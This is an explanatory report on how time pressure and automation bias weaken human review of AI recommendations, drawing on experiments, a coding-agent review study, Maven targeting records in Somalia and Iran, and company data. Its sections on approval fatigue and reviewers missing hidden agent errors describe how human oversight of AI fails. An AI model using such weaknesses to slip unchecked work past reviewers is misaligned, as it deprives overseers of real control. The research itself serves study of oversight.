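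When a reviewer sees an AI agent's recommendation first, it becomes her starting point. Psychologists call this anchoring. People adjust away from the first answer they see, and they stop adjusting sooner when short of time. A second reviewer adds little protection if he starts from the same recommendation, since both may approve the same mistake.

People who only approve answers get little practice at working them out, so over time they also become worse at noticing wrong ones. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators whose machines do most of the work are the least prepared to take over when the machines fail. If an organisation later gives its reviewers more time, they may no longer have the skill to check the answers well.

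### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the effect of a deadline. They asked 316 people, recruited online, to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each case listed symptoms and rules from which a person could work out the best medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so its average score was 0.70.

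Some people saw one clock counting down the 20-minute session and another suggesting 60 seconds for each alien. The others saw no clock. Within each of these groups, some people had no AI, some saw its advice along with the puzzle, and some had to give their own answer before they saw the advice and could change their minds. (Another group got a mixture of the three.)

| Arrangement | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Share of bad advice followed |
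|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clock | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No AI, clock | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice first, no clock | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice first, clock | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, clock | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, time pressure almost halved the time they took and made them much more likely to follow bad advice, meaning advice to use an inferior or wrong medicine. But their average score fell by only 0.03, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time.

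At these rates, a person working without time pressure solves about 47 puzzles an hour and follows about 8 pieces of bad advice. Under time pressure, the same person solves about 88 and follows about 21. Because they also give many more good answers, whether the added speed is worthwhile depends, as in the earlier model of errors, on how much harm each mistake does.

Hurried people also make mistakes without AI, which is a fair argument for AI-assisted review. Time pressure lowered the unaided group's score from 0.66 to 0.51, while hurried people who saw the AI's advice first scored 0.74. If the deadline can't move, removing the AI may make decisions worse.

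But the same figures give little support for relying on human reviewers as a safeguard. Under time pressure, people with AI advice scored only slightly better than the AI's own 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half that followed it less often did better than the AI alone. For the other half, 41 seconds of human review per puzzle did not measurably improve on the AI's accuracy.

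An earlier experiment by the same team, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, gave weaker results. Those who saw the advice first followed bad advice 51 per cent of the time without the clock and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it was removed, which would hide some of its effect. This also suggests that a busy spell can leave reviewers with hurried habits.

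The task involved aliens and was new to all the participants, and no lives were at stake. The researchers set the quality of the AI's advice themselves, so the finding doesn't go out of date as AI models improve. A more accurate system would give people bad advice less often, but it might also make them less watchful.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with a military task, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they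 described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think complete novices distrust AI, while people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand it.

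Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. People averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and the advice in the main rounds was right only about half the time, so it is hard to say how much they should have relied on it. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having less time.

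Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. One hypothesis was that officers would rely on software more than civilians do, because modern war pushes them to decide quickly.

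The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians, in 6.5 per cent of trials compared with 11.6 per cent. A summary table in the same paper gives higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio. The cadets also paid more attention to the source's reliability, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For the civilians, the two figures were almost equal.

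Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI caused the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can identify an aircraft have less reason to change their answers. AI chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys. Cadets are students, so the result may not apply to officers who have worked with such software for years.

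Long use could matter because a system in service should be right far more often than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If 1 per cent of the targeting team's 1,000 hourly recommendations are wrong, each of the 20 people reviews 50 an hour and sees a wrong one about every two hours. Each person would have 72 seconds to notice the error, after about 99 correct recommendations.

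### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers seem wary of AI when asked about it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented AI systems for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The systems' features varied at random so that the researcher could estimate how much each one mattered.

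Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko concludes that, contrary to some scholars' claims, officers do not defer to machines uncritically. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) had already reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

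These attitudes may not predict what people decide under time pressure. An officer who wants people to stay in control may still approve a recommendation she has had 14 seconds to read.

People can also trust software too little, rejecting its advice even when there is good reason to follow it. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study, apparently *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a realistic replica of a military targeting system. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the software's advice made people less averse to it and led them to consider it more thoughtfully.

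So overreliance may be weaker when lives are at stake than in a game about aliens. But extra suspicion doesn't protect civilians when the software correctly recommends against firing. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

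### Reviewing an agent's work

Wood and colleagues caution that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. The systems in the experiments with aliens and aircraft gave a single answer, which a person could compare with the evidence on the screen, whereas an agent's result may come from many steps that nobody watched.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review AI output, using interviews and a laboratory experiment. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when they were busy, when the task seemed unimportant or when the system had been right several times. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." The interviews can suggest why people stop checking, but they can't show how often people miss something.

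In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that an automatic test caught, and in the last two it had an error that the test missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the test covered only basic functions, and they set no deadline. Even so, participants fixed the error that the test missed in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

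In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test. Only 35 of those checks produced evidence that could expose the error, and participants misread that evidence in five of the 35. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People therefore need both time to check and knowledge of what to look for.

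Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others. But a manager who rewarded fast approvals would have favoured the people who missed the errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

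*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, a habit called approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can review them, and people lose the skill to judge the work as they hand over more of it. This position paper relies on argument and earlier research and reports no new experiment.

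Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence that people take shortcuts when checking AI. Evidence about lasting loss of skill is harder to collect because researchers must follow the same people over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

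One proposed trial would measure a "skilling effect", the difference in performance between people who lose the software after using it for some time and people who never had it. For example, if reviewers who had used it for six months got 70 per cent of cases right on the day it was switched off, and those who had never used it got 78 per cent, the skilling effect would be a loss of 8 percentage points. The trial would introduce the software to some people at different times and withdraw it from others at different times, while further groups had it throughout or never. An organisation could use the same design to test how agents affect its reviewers' skills before relying on those reviewers as a safeguard.

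### What the remedies cost in time

Reviewing only high-stakes cases gives reviewers more time for each one without adding staff. If one in ten of the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour is high-stakes, 20 people have 12 minutes for each, and four people have nearly two and a half. But nobody reviews the other 900, and if the software is wrong on 1 per cent of those, nine wrong decisions go ahead every hour. The software may also have to rate the stakes, and if it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, it will probably underrate the danger to civilians too.

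Swaroop and colleagues come closest to measuring selective review, although they sorted puzzles by difficulty rather than stakes. Among people under time pressure who tended to follow bad advice, having to answer before seeing the advice raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. It did not help them on easy puzzles, and it slowed down more sceptical people without making them clearly more accurate. In the group that worked under a mix of arrangements, answering first took 66 seconds and seeing the advice first took 43. If an organisation required answering first in only a quarter of its cases, the extra 23 seconds would average out to about 6 seconds per case. But it would have to know in advance which cases were hard and which reviewers were too trusting. The researchers found that people's behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second half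 fairly well, but they had not planned this analysis as a test of the selective approach.

A forced delay would stop people from approving a recommendation the moment it appears. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and others in which people given more time were less anchored to the AI's recommendation. But a delay may achieve little if people don't use it. The programmers had no deadline and still missed most hidden errors, and the puzzle-solvers kept working fast after their timer was removed. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 decisions also takes more than eight person-hours. That is over 40 per cent of the time a team of 20 has in an hour, and about twice what four reviewers have.

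There is better support for showing people the evidence and asking for their own answer before they see the recommendation. Under time pressure, people who did this followed 44 per cent of bad advice instead of 59 per cent, and took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. If targeting decisions took as long as the puzzles, a team of 20 would have time for the 55 seconds, but a team of four would have only 14 seconds per decision, which is too short even for the faster arrangement.

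Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not clearly improve decisions overall. The average score was 0.76 when people answered first and 0.74 when they saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. People who have already worked out an answer may discount good advice as well as bad. In an earlier study by Cao and others, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss, people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. The extra seconds needed to answer first are therefore most worthwhile when following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

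Giving people reasons for a recommendation protects them less from bad advice than making them reason for themselves before they see it. In the alien puzzles, the AI always gave a short reason that people could check, yet hurried people who saw its advice at the start still followed most of the bad advice. Explanations may help more when people are too suspicious of the AI. In the targeting study, they persuaded suspicious people to consider advice they would otherwise have rejected.

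Training takes time away from the job but needn't slow each decision. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the cadets' other advantages could also explain them. The programming experiment is more encouraging. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 per cent in those tasks to 51 per cent in the next three. More of their checks were suited to the task, though they didn't check more often. However, everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

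Alertness may also fade quickly. When a hidden error came right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, participants fixed it in 1 of 11 cases. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

If the effect is real, reviewers need frequent reminders that the software can be wrong. A team could plant known errors among its ordinary cases and later tell reviewers which ones they missed, as long as it could remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them. Planting one error for every 50 decisions would add 20 cases an hour, which would take 24 minutes to review at 72 seconds each. Dissanayake and colleagues used planted errors to measure oversight but have not tested whether they improve it.

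Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skill at the underlying work. Two hours of unaided practice in a 40-hour week would use 5 per cent of a reviewer's time. To find out whether that is enough, the organisation would have to switch the software off occasionally and measure how well reviewers do the work without it.

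## Military systems in use: claims, records and results

American forces already use AI targeting software in war, mainly the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Its record could show whether the gains seen in trials also occur in real operations, but much of that record is secret, and most of the public figures come from officials, Palantir or people who worked on the project.

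### What Maven does at each step

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, after drones had for years recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project's early algorithms labelled objects in images. The later Maven Smart System puts those labels on a map with other intelligence and lets staff plan and order a strike from the same screen.

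*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSIS) and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describe the steps.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in drone video and satellite images | Look at the marked objects |
| Identify | Combines images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Confirm or correct the label |
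| Choose a weapon | Ranks available units by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | Decide whether to strike |
| Strike | Passes the order to the chosen unit | Carry out the attack |
| Assess | Shows footage of the result and stores damage assessments | Judge the damage |

Much of the time saved may come from collecting information faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are his impression rather than a measurement. If they are right, software that cut collection from 97 minutes to 7 would make a 100-minute task ten times faster without shortening the 3 minutes of analysis.

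Palantir later added language models to the system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024, though the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic. Commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

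Palantir also supplies Maven Agent Studio, which CSIS describes as providing interactive assistants. An assistant that only answers an analyst's questions is not an agent in the sense used here. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described software closer to an agent, which took in detections from drones and recommended next steps. Such demonstrations show what the product can do, but not how often military staff use it that way.

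An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. These are the numbers of targets the system can process, and "process" could mean anything from listing a target to preparing a complete strike.

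### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 soldiers using it did the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's paper, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in August 2024. She wrote that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, and the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

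The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which troops find possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to firing units. Each exercise starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Defense News' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024) reports at least ten of these exercises since late 2020.

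Accounts differ on when the corps reached this standard. CSIS dates it to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date it to 2022 in *Beyond Targeting*. They say that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked with their center on the analysis.

It is also unclear what level of performance the corps matched. Probasco gives no time, number of targets or error rate with the claim, and she considered details of how the Army uses the system unsuitable for publication. An opinion article from Baptist News Global says the 2003 team took 45 minutes to work through the targeting process, and that Maven's first test took more than 12 hours. If the corps matched the 45 minutes, it cut the labour required from 1,500 person-hours to about 15 but did not shorten the cycle.

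The two staffs may not be comparable either. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, and its 2,000 people may have included many who supported it from elsewhere. Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, and Probasco doesn't say whether the count of 20 includes them.

Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has since claimed a smaller reduction in staff. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying a report in The Economist, he said that planning an operation as large as the Iraq War took only a tenth as many people with the system. Planning a whole operation is a broader task than running a targeting cell, so both figures could be right. But a headquarters of 2,000 would need 200 people by his estimate and 20 by the earlier one.

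Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco reports this as a hope, not a result. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a system that can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, but software can produce nominations at that rate whether or not anyone has time to judge them.

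### How often the software is right

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. These figures became public in early 2024, so they describe older models than those in use today. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still cited the 60 per cent figure in March 2026. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). No newer comparison with analysts seems to be public.

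Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets if the analysts can't watch all the footage. If 1,000 enemy vehicles appear in a week of video and analysts have time to watch a tenth of it, they find 84 vehicles at 84 per cent accuracy. Software that scans all the video at 60 per cent accuracy marks 600, and if analysts correctly confirm 84 per cent of those, they find 504.

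This calculation leaves out false alarms, which are the greater danger to civilians. The software could have marked hundreds of farm trucks as military vehicles without changing its 60 per cent success rate.

Accuracy has also varied widely with terrain and weather. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, cites Manson's finding that the first models were right less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. In Ukraine, according to the website AIChief, algorithms trained on deserts recognised tanks in snow poorly until developers retrained them with new satellite images.

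Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed a similar drop in accuracy when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve the algorithm, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is one of the few reports of effective human oversight of a fielded system. But the soldiers had engineers close at hand and were firing at practice targets, so they could stop without much risk.

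Ukraine has the most experience of drones that steer themselves towards a target, but there is little public evidence on their hit rates. Livingstone reports one Ukrainian drone maker's estimate that automatic targeting hits fewer than half of its targets. The estimate covers only the last moments of a weapon's flight, so it doesn't show how long commanders took to decide or how a headquarters system such as Maven would perform.

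Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had detected the vehicle correctly but could not identify the people inside.

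### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the system existed. This implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. CSIS doesn't name the earlier campaign used for comparison or show how it reached the tenfold figure, and an earlier campaign could have been slower because it had fewer aircraft or fewer targets on its list.

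Much of the first day's work appears to have been done before the war. The usual air tasking process takes at least 72 hours, so unless commanders bypassed it, crews who flew on the first day were following plans that staff had started three or more days earlier. Baptist News Global reports that almost 900 of the targets came in the first 12 hours. If so, the pace may have dropped sharply in the second half of the day, as one would expect once forces had worked through a prepared list.

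Old intelligence files probably contributed to that list. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the first-day strike on a school in Minab found that the command's maps still did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use long before. Maven may well have helped staff assemble the list, but if so, its speed mattered more during the weeks of preparation than on the first day.

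The pace then fell, settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Staff still had Maven, so a change in software is unlikely to explain the decline. Commanders may have run short of munitions or worthwhile targets, or chosen to strike less often.

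By Manson's figures, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. After three weeks, American forces were hitting at most about 500 a day. The effect of language models on the number of strikes depends on how many suggested targets people rejected. If most were fit to strike, the increase would have made no difference to the total. But if people rejected nine out of ten, the extra capacity would have raised the number of strikes from 100 a day to 500. The rejection rate would also give some indication of how critically people reviewed the software's suggestions.

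Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary critical of the Pentagon, says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the campaign. If so, too few strikes were planned without Maven for analysts to compare results with and without it.

Faster targeting also strains slower parts of the force. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. They propose AI tools for planning resupply and air missions, and think these could shorten the 72-hour process considerably. They identify data as the main obstacle, since individual units keep much of it in slides and spreadsheets in their own formats.

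### Whether the pace served the campaign

American officials argue that rapid, repeated strikes disabled Iran's forces and kept them from rebuilding. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This resembles Boyd's claim about getting inside an opponent's loop.

The White House figures measure output, listing more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, but they don't test the claims about speed. To show that speed prevented rebuilding, officials would need to report how many of the damaged sites were working again a week later. To show that Iran couldn't react in time, they could report how often launchers or commanders had moved before a strike arrived. A full assessment would also cover whether the damage brought the United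 States closer to its political aims.

Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that US and Israeli air strikes hit 10 hospitals and nearly two dozen more schools in the weeks after Minab. This is evidence against official claims of precision, but it can't establish that speed caused the harm without records of how staff chose each target and how long they spent checking it.

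CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no test of either. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check what they approve.

The number of strikes alone can't show which of them is right. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour. If 20 people worked on them without a break, each target would get nearly half an hour of one person's time, far more than the 72 seconds available at 1,000 decisions an hour. If the same 20 people sorted through 5,000 candidates a day, each candidate would get under six minutes. Neither the actual number of reviewers nor the share of their time spent checking is public.

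### Agents now in service

The Pentagon and the Army have also announced agents that work for longer stretches. All the speed figures come from the organisations that built or run the agents.

| Agents | Self-reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Options for commanders "within seconds" | The Pentagon |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Six months' work in two days | The head of the command |
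| Cyber agent built alongside the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours cut to 15 | The officer whose team built it |
| Reporting agent for the football World Cup | 20 minutes cut to 90 seconds | The same officer |

Agent Network, which scans intelligence and drafts options for commanders, is the system most directly relevant to targeting. When it was announced in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". But *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports from the same announcement that testing and operational evaluation were still to come, so the launch is weak evidence that commanders were already relying on the system. The Pentagon gave no accuracy figures.

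Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of opponents, appears to be further along. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, Ceder reports in Military Times. That is a reduction from about 125 working days to 2 if the officer worked on nothing else, but the agent replaced much less labour if the officer spent months waiting for data or doing other work. The figure also doesn't show how long people then took to check the result.

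The command gives each agent the same role as a human worker, and a board decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised. Eubank said all work currently has a human in the loop. But Ceder also reports that teams of agents check in with human colleagues daily. If an agent acts between check-ins, people are at most on the loop. If it waits for their approval, a task that took it seconds could be delayed until the next check-in.

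The other two figures come from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force. MeriTalk reports that his team built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and that the agent cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. This claim is more plausible than "seconds" because 15 hours leaves time for people to do part of the work. Hetrick did not say how many times his team had measured the reduction or how good the results were.

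His team's other agent wrote short incident reports for the White House task force on the World Cup, working with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. Saving 18 and a half minutes on a report could matter a great deal if officials can't respond until they have read it. Hetrick said the time saved let them coordinate their response, but he didn't say whether help reached anyone sooner.

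### Somalia before and after Maven

The best available comparison of outcomes over several years concerns a much earlier version of Maven. Its computer vision arrived in December 2017 at a base in Somalia used by American special forces. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, using records from Airwars, a British group that documents civilian harm. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

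| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the extra deaths. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. One would expect software meant to find targets faster to lead to more strikes, and the figures do not support the claim that it made strikes safer.

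But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

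The timing suggests that strikes began to rise before Maven arrived, so Maven can't have caused the first increase, though it may have contributed to the later one. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts use the same definitions, about 45 of the 64 strikes in the earlier period fell outside 2016, nearly all of them in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled in 2017, the year of the new rules, before rising to an average of about 77 a year once Maven was in place.

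Maven may also have prevented some harm that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. To find out, researchers would have to compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation that Airwars published, that the number of strikes that used it is classified. He considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

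Even the military may not always have records showing whether AI was used in a strike. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), another investigation with Airwars, examined American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. A senior official had boasted that AI helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used.

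Somalia would be an obvious place to repeat the comparison with a newer version of Maven, because the United States is bombing the country more often than ever. By 3 December 2026, the military's Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there that year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*). But the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, so researchers would have to rely on local reports and groups such as Airwars to count deaths.

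## Companies using AI agents: records and surveys

Companies measure their results in sales, profit and finished work more regularly than armed forces measure theirs, so it is easier to check whether faster decisions helped a company. Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied whether firms that decide quickly also grow faster and earn more.

### Do quick-deciding firms do better?

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance, at eight microcomputer firms. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management in 1984 and 1985, when new technology and IBM's arrival were changing the market rapidly. She timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. The four fast firms took 1.5 to 4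 months, with an average of 2.4, and the four slow firms took 6 to 18 months, with an average of 12. Eisenhardt concluded that the fast firms' way of deciding led to better performance.

The fast teams used more information than the slow teams and considered more alternatives, but they preferred current reports on their operations and competitors to forecasts. They also took advice from experienced advisers and had ways of settling disagreements. AI agents could plausibly supply current information and draft alternatives, but they may do little to settle a dispute between the heads of sales and engineering. Eisenhardt measured time only until the firm committed to a decision, so a quick decision could still have led to a slow launch.

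Later researchers used larger samples. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data from 318 chief executives, collected between 1996 and 2000. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) reports that this study linked faster decisions to higher growth and profit. It also reports that Judge and Miller found in 1991 that speed was associated with better performance in fast-changing industries but not in slow-changing ones.

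Other findings suggest the opposite. Shepherd and colleagues cite Forbes (2005), who found that new firms were less likely to survive if they made strategic decisions fast. Perlow and others (2002) described a company that fell into a cycle of ever quicker decisions and went bankrupt.

Part of the explanation may be how easily a firm can recover from mistakes. Shepherd and colleagues studied 117 strategic decisions at British firms. They asked different managers about each decision's speed and its quality, so that describing a decision as quick could not influence a manager's rating of its quality. They argue that a firm in a growing market can correct a bad decision, while a firm in a harsh market may not be able to. They found that this difference between markets substantially changed the expected benefit of speed in fast-changing industries, so rapid change in an industry is not enough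 reason to decide faster.

None of these researchers made some firms decide faster and then compared them with the rest, so speed may simply be a sign of a good firm. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) linked faster decisions across 151 firms to chief executives with greater cognitive ability and more tolerance for risk. If able executives both decide faster and choose better, telling a less able one to hurry may achieve nothing. A favourable market could also explain the link between speed and performance, because it raises profits and, as Baum and Wally found with hypothetical choices, goes with faster decisions. Baum and Wally looked at performance after the decisions, which makes it less likely that success came first but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

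This research also concerns rare strategic choices, some of which took a year. A company that uses agents for refunds or programming is speeding up thousands of routine decisions, and it can't assume that doing so will bring the same benefit.

### A company that set out to double its output

Comparing workers with their own past performance removes some of this uncertainty, because a worker's lasting abilities don't change between the two periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for engineers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

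A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. Other people or automated tools can review it, and the company then either merges it into the main code or closes it. Each pull request is therefore a small decision with a recorded start and finish. Developers may later revert (undo) a change that turns out badly, which gives researchers a rough sign of the outcome.

The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers mainly used Cursor and then Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Among developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their output did not come close to doubling until the tenth month.

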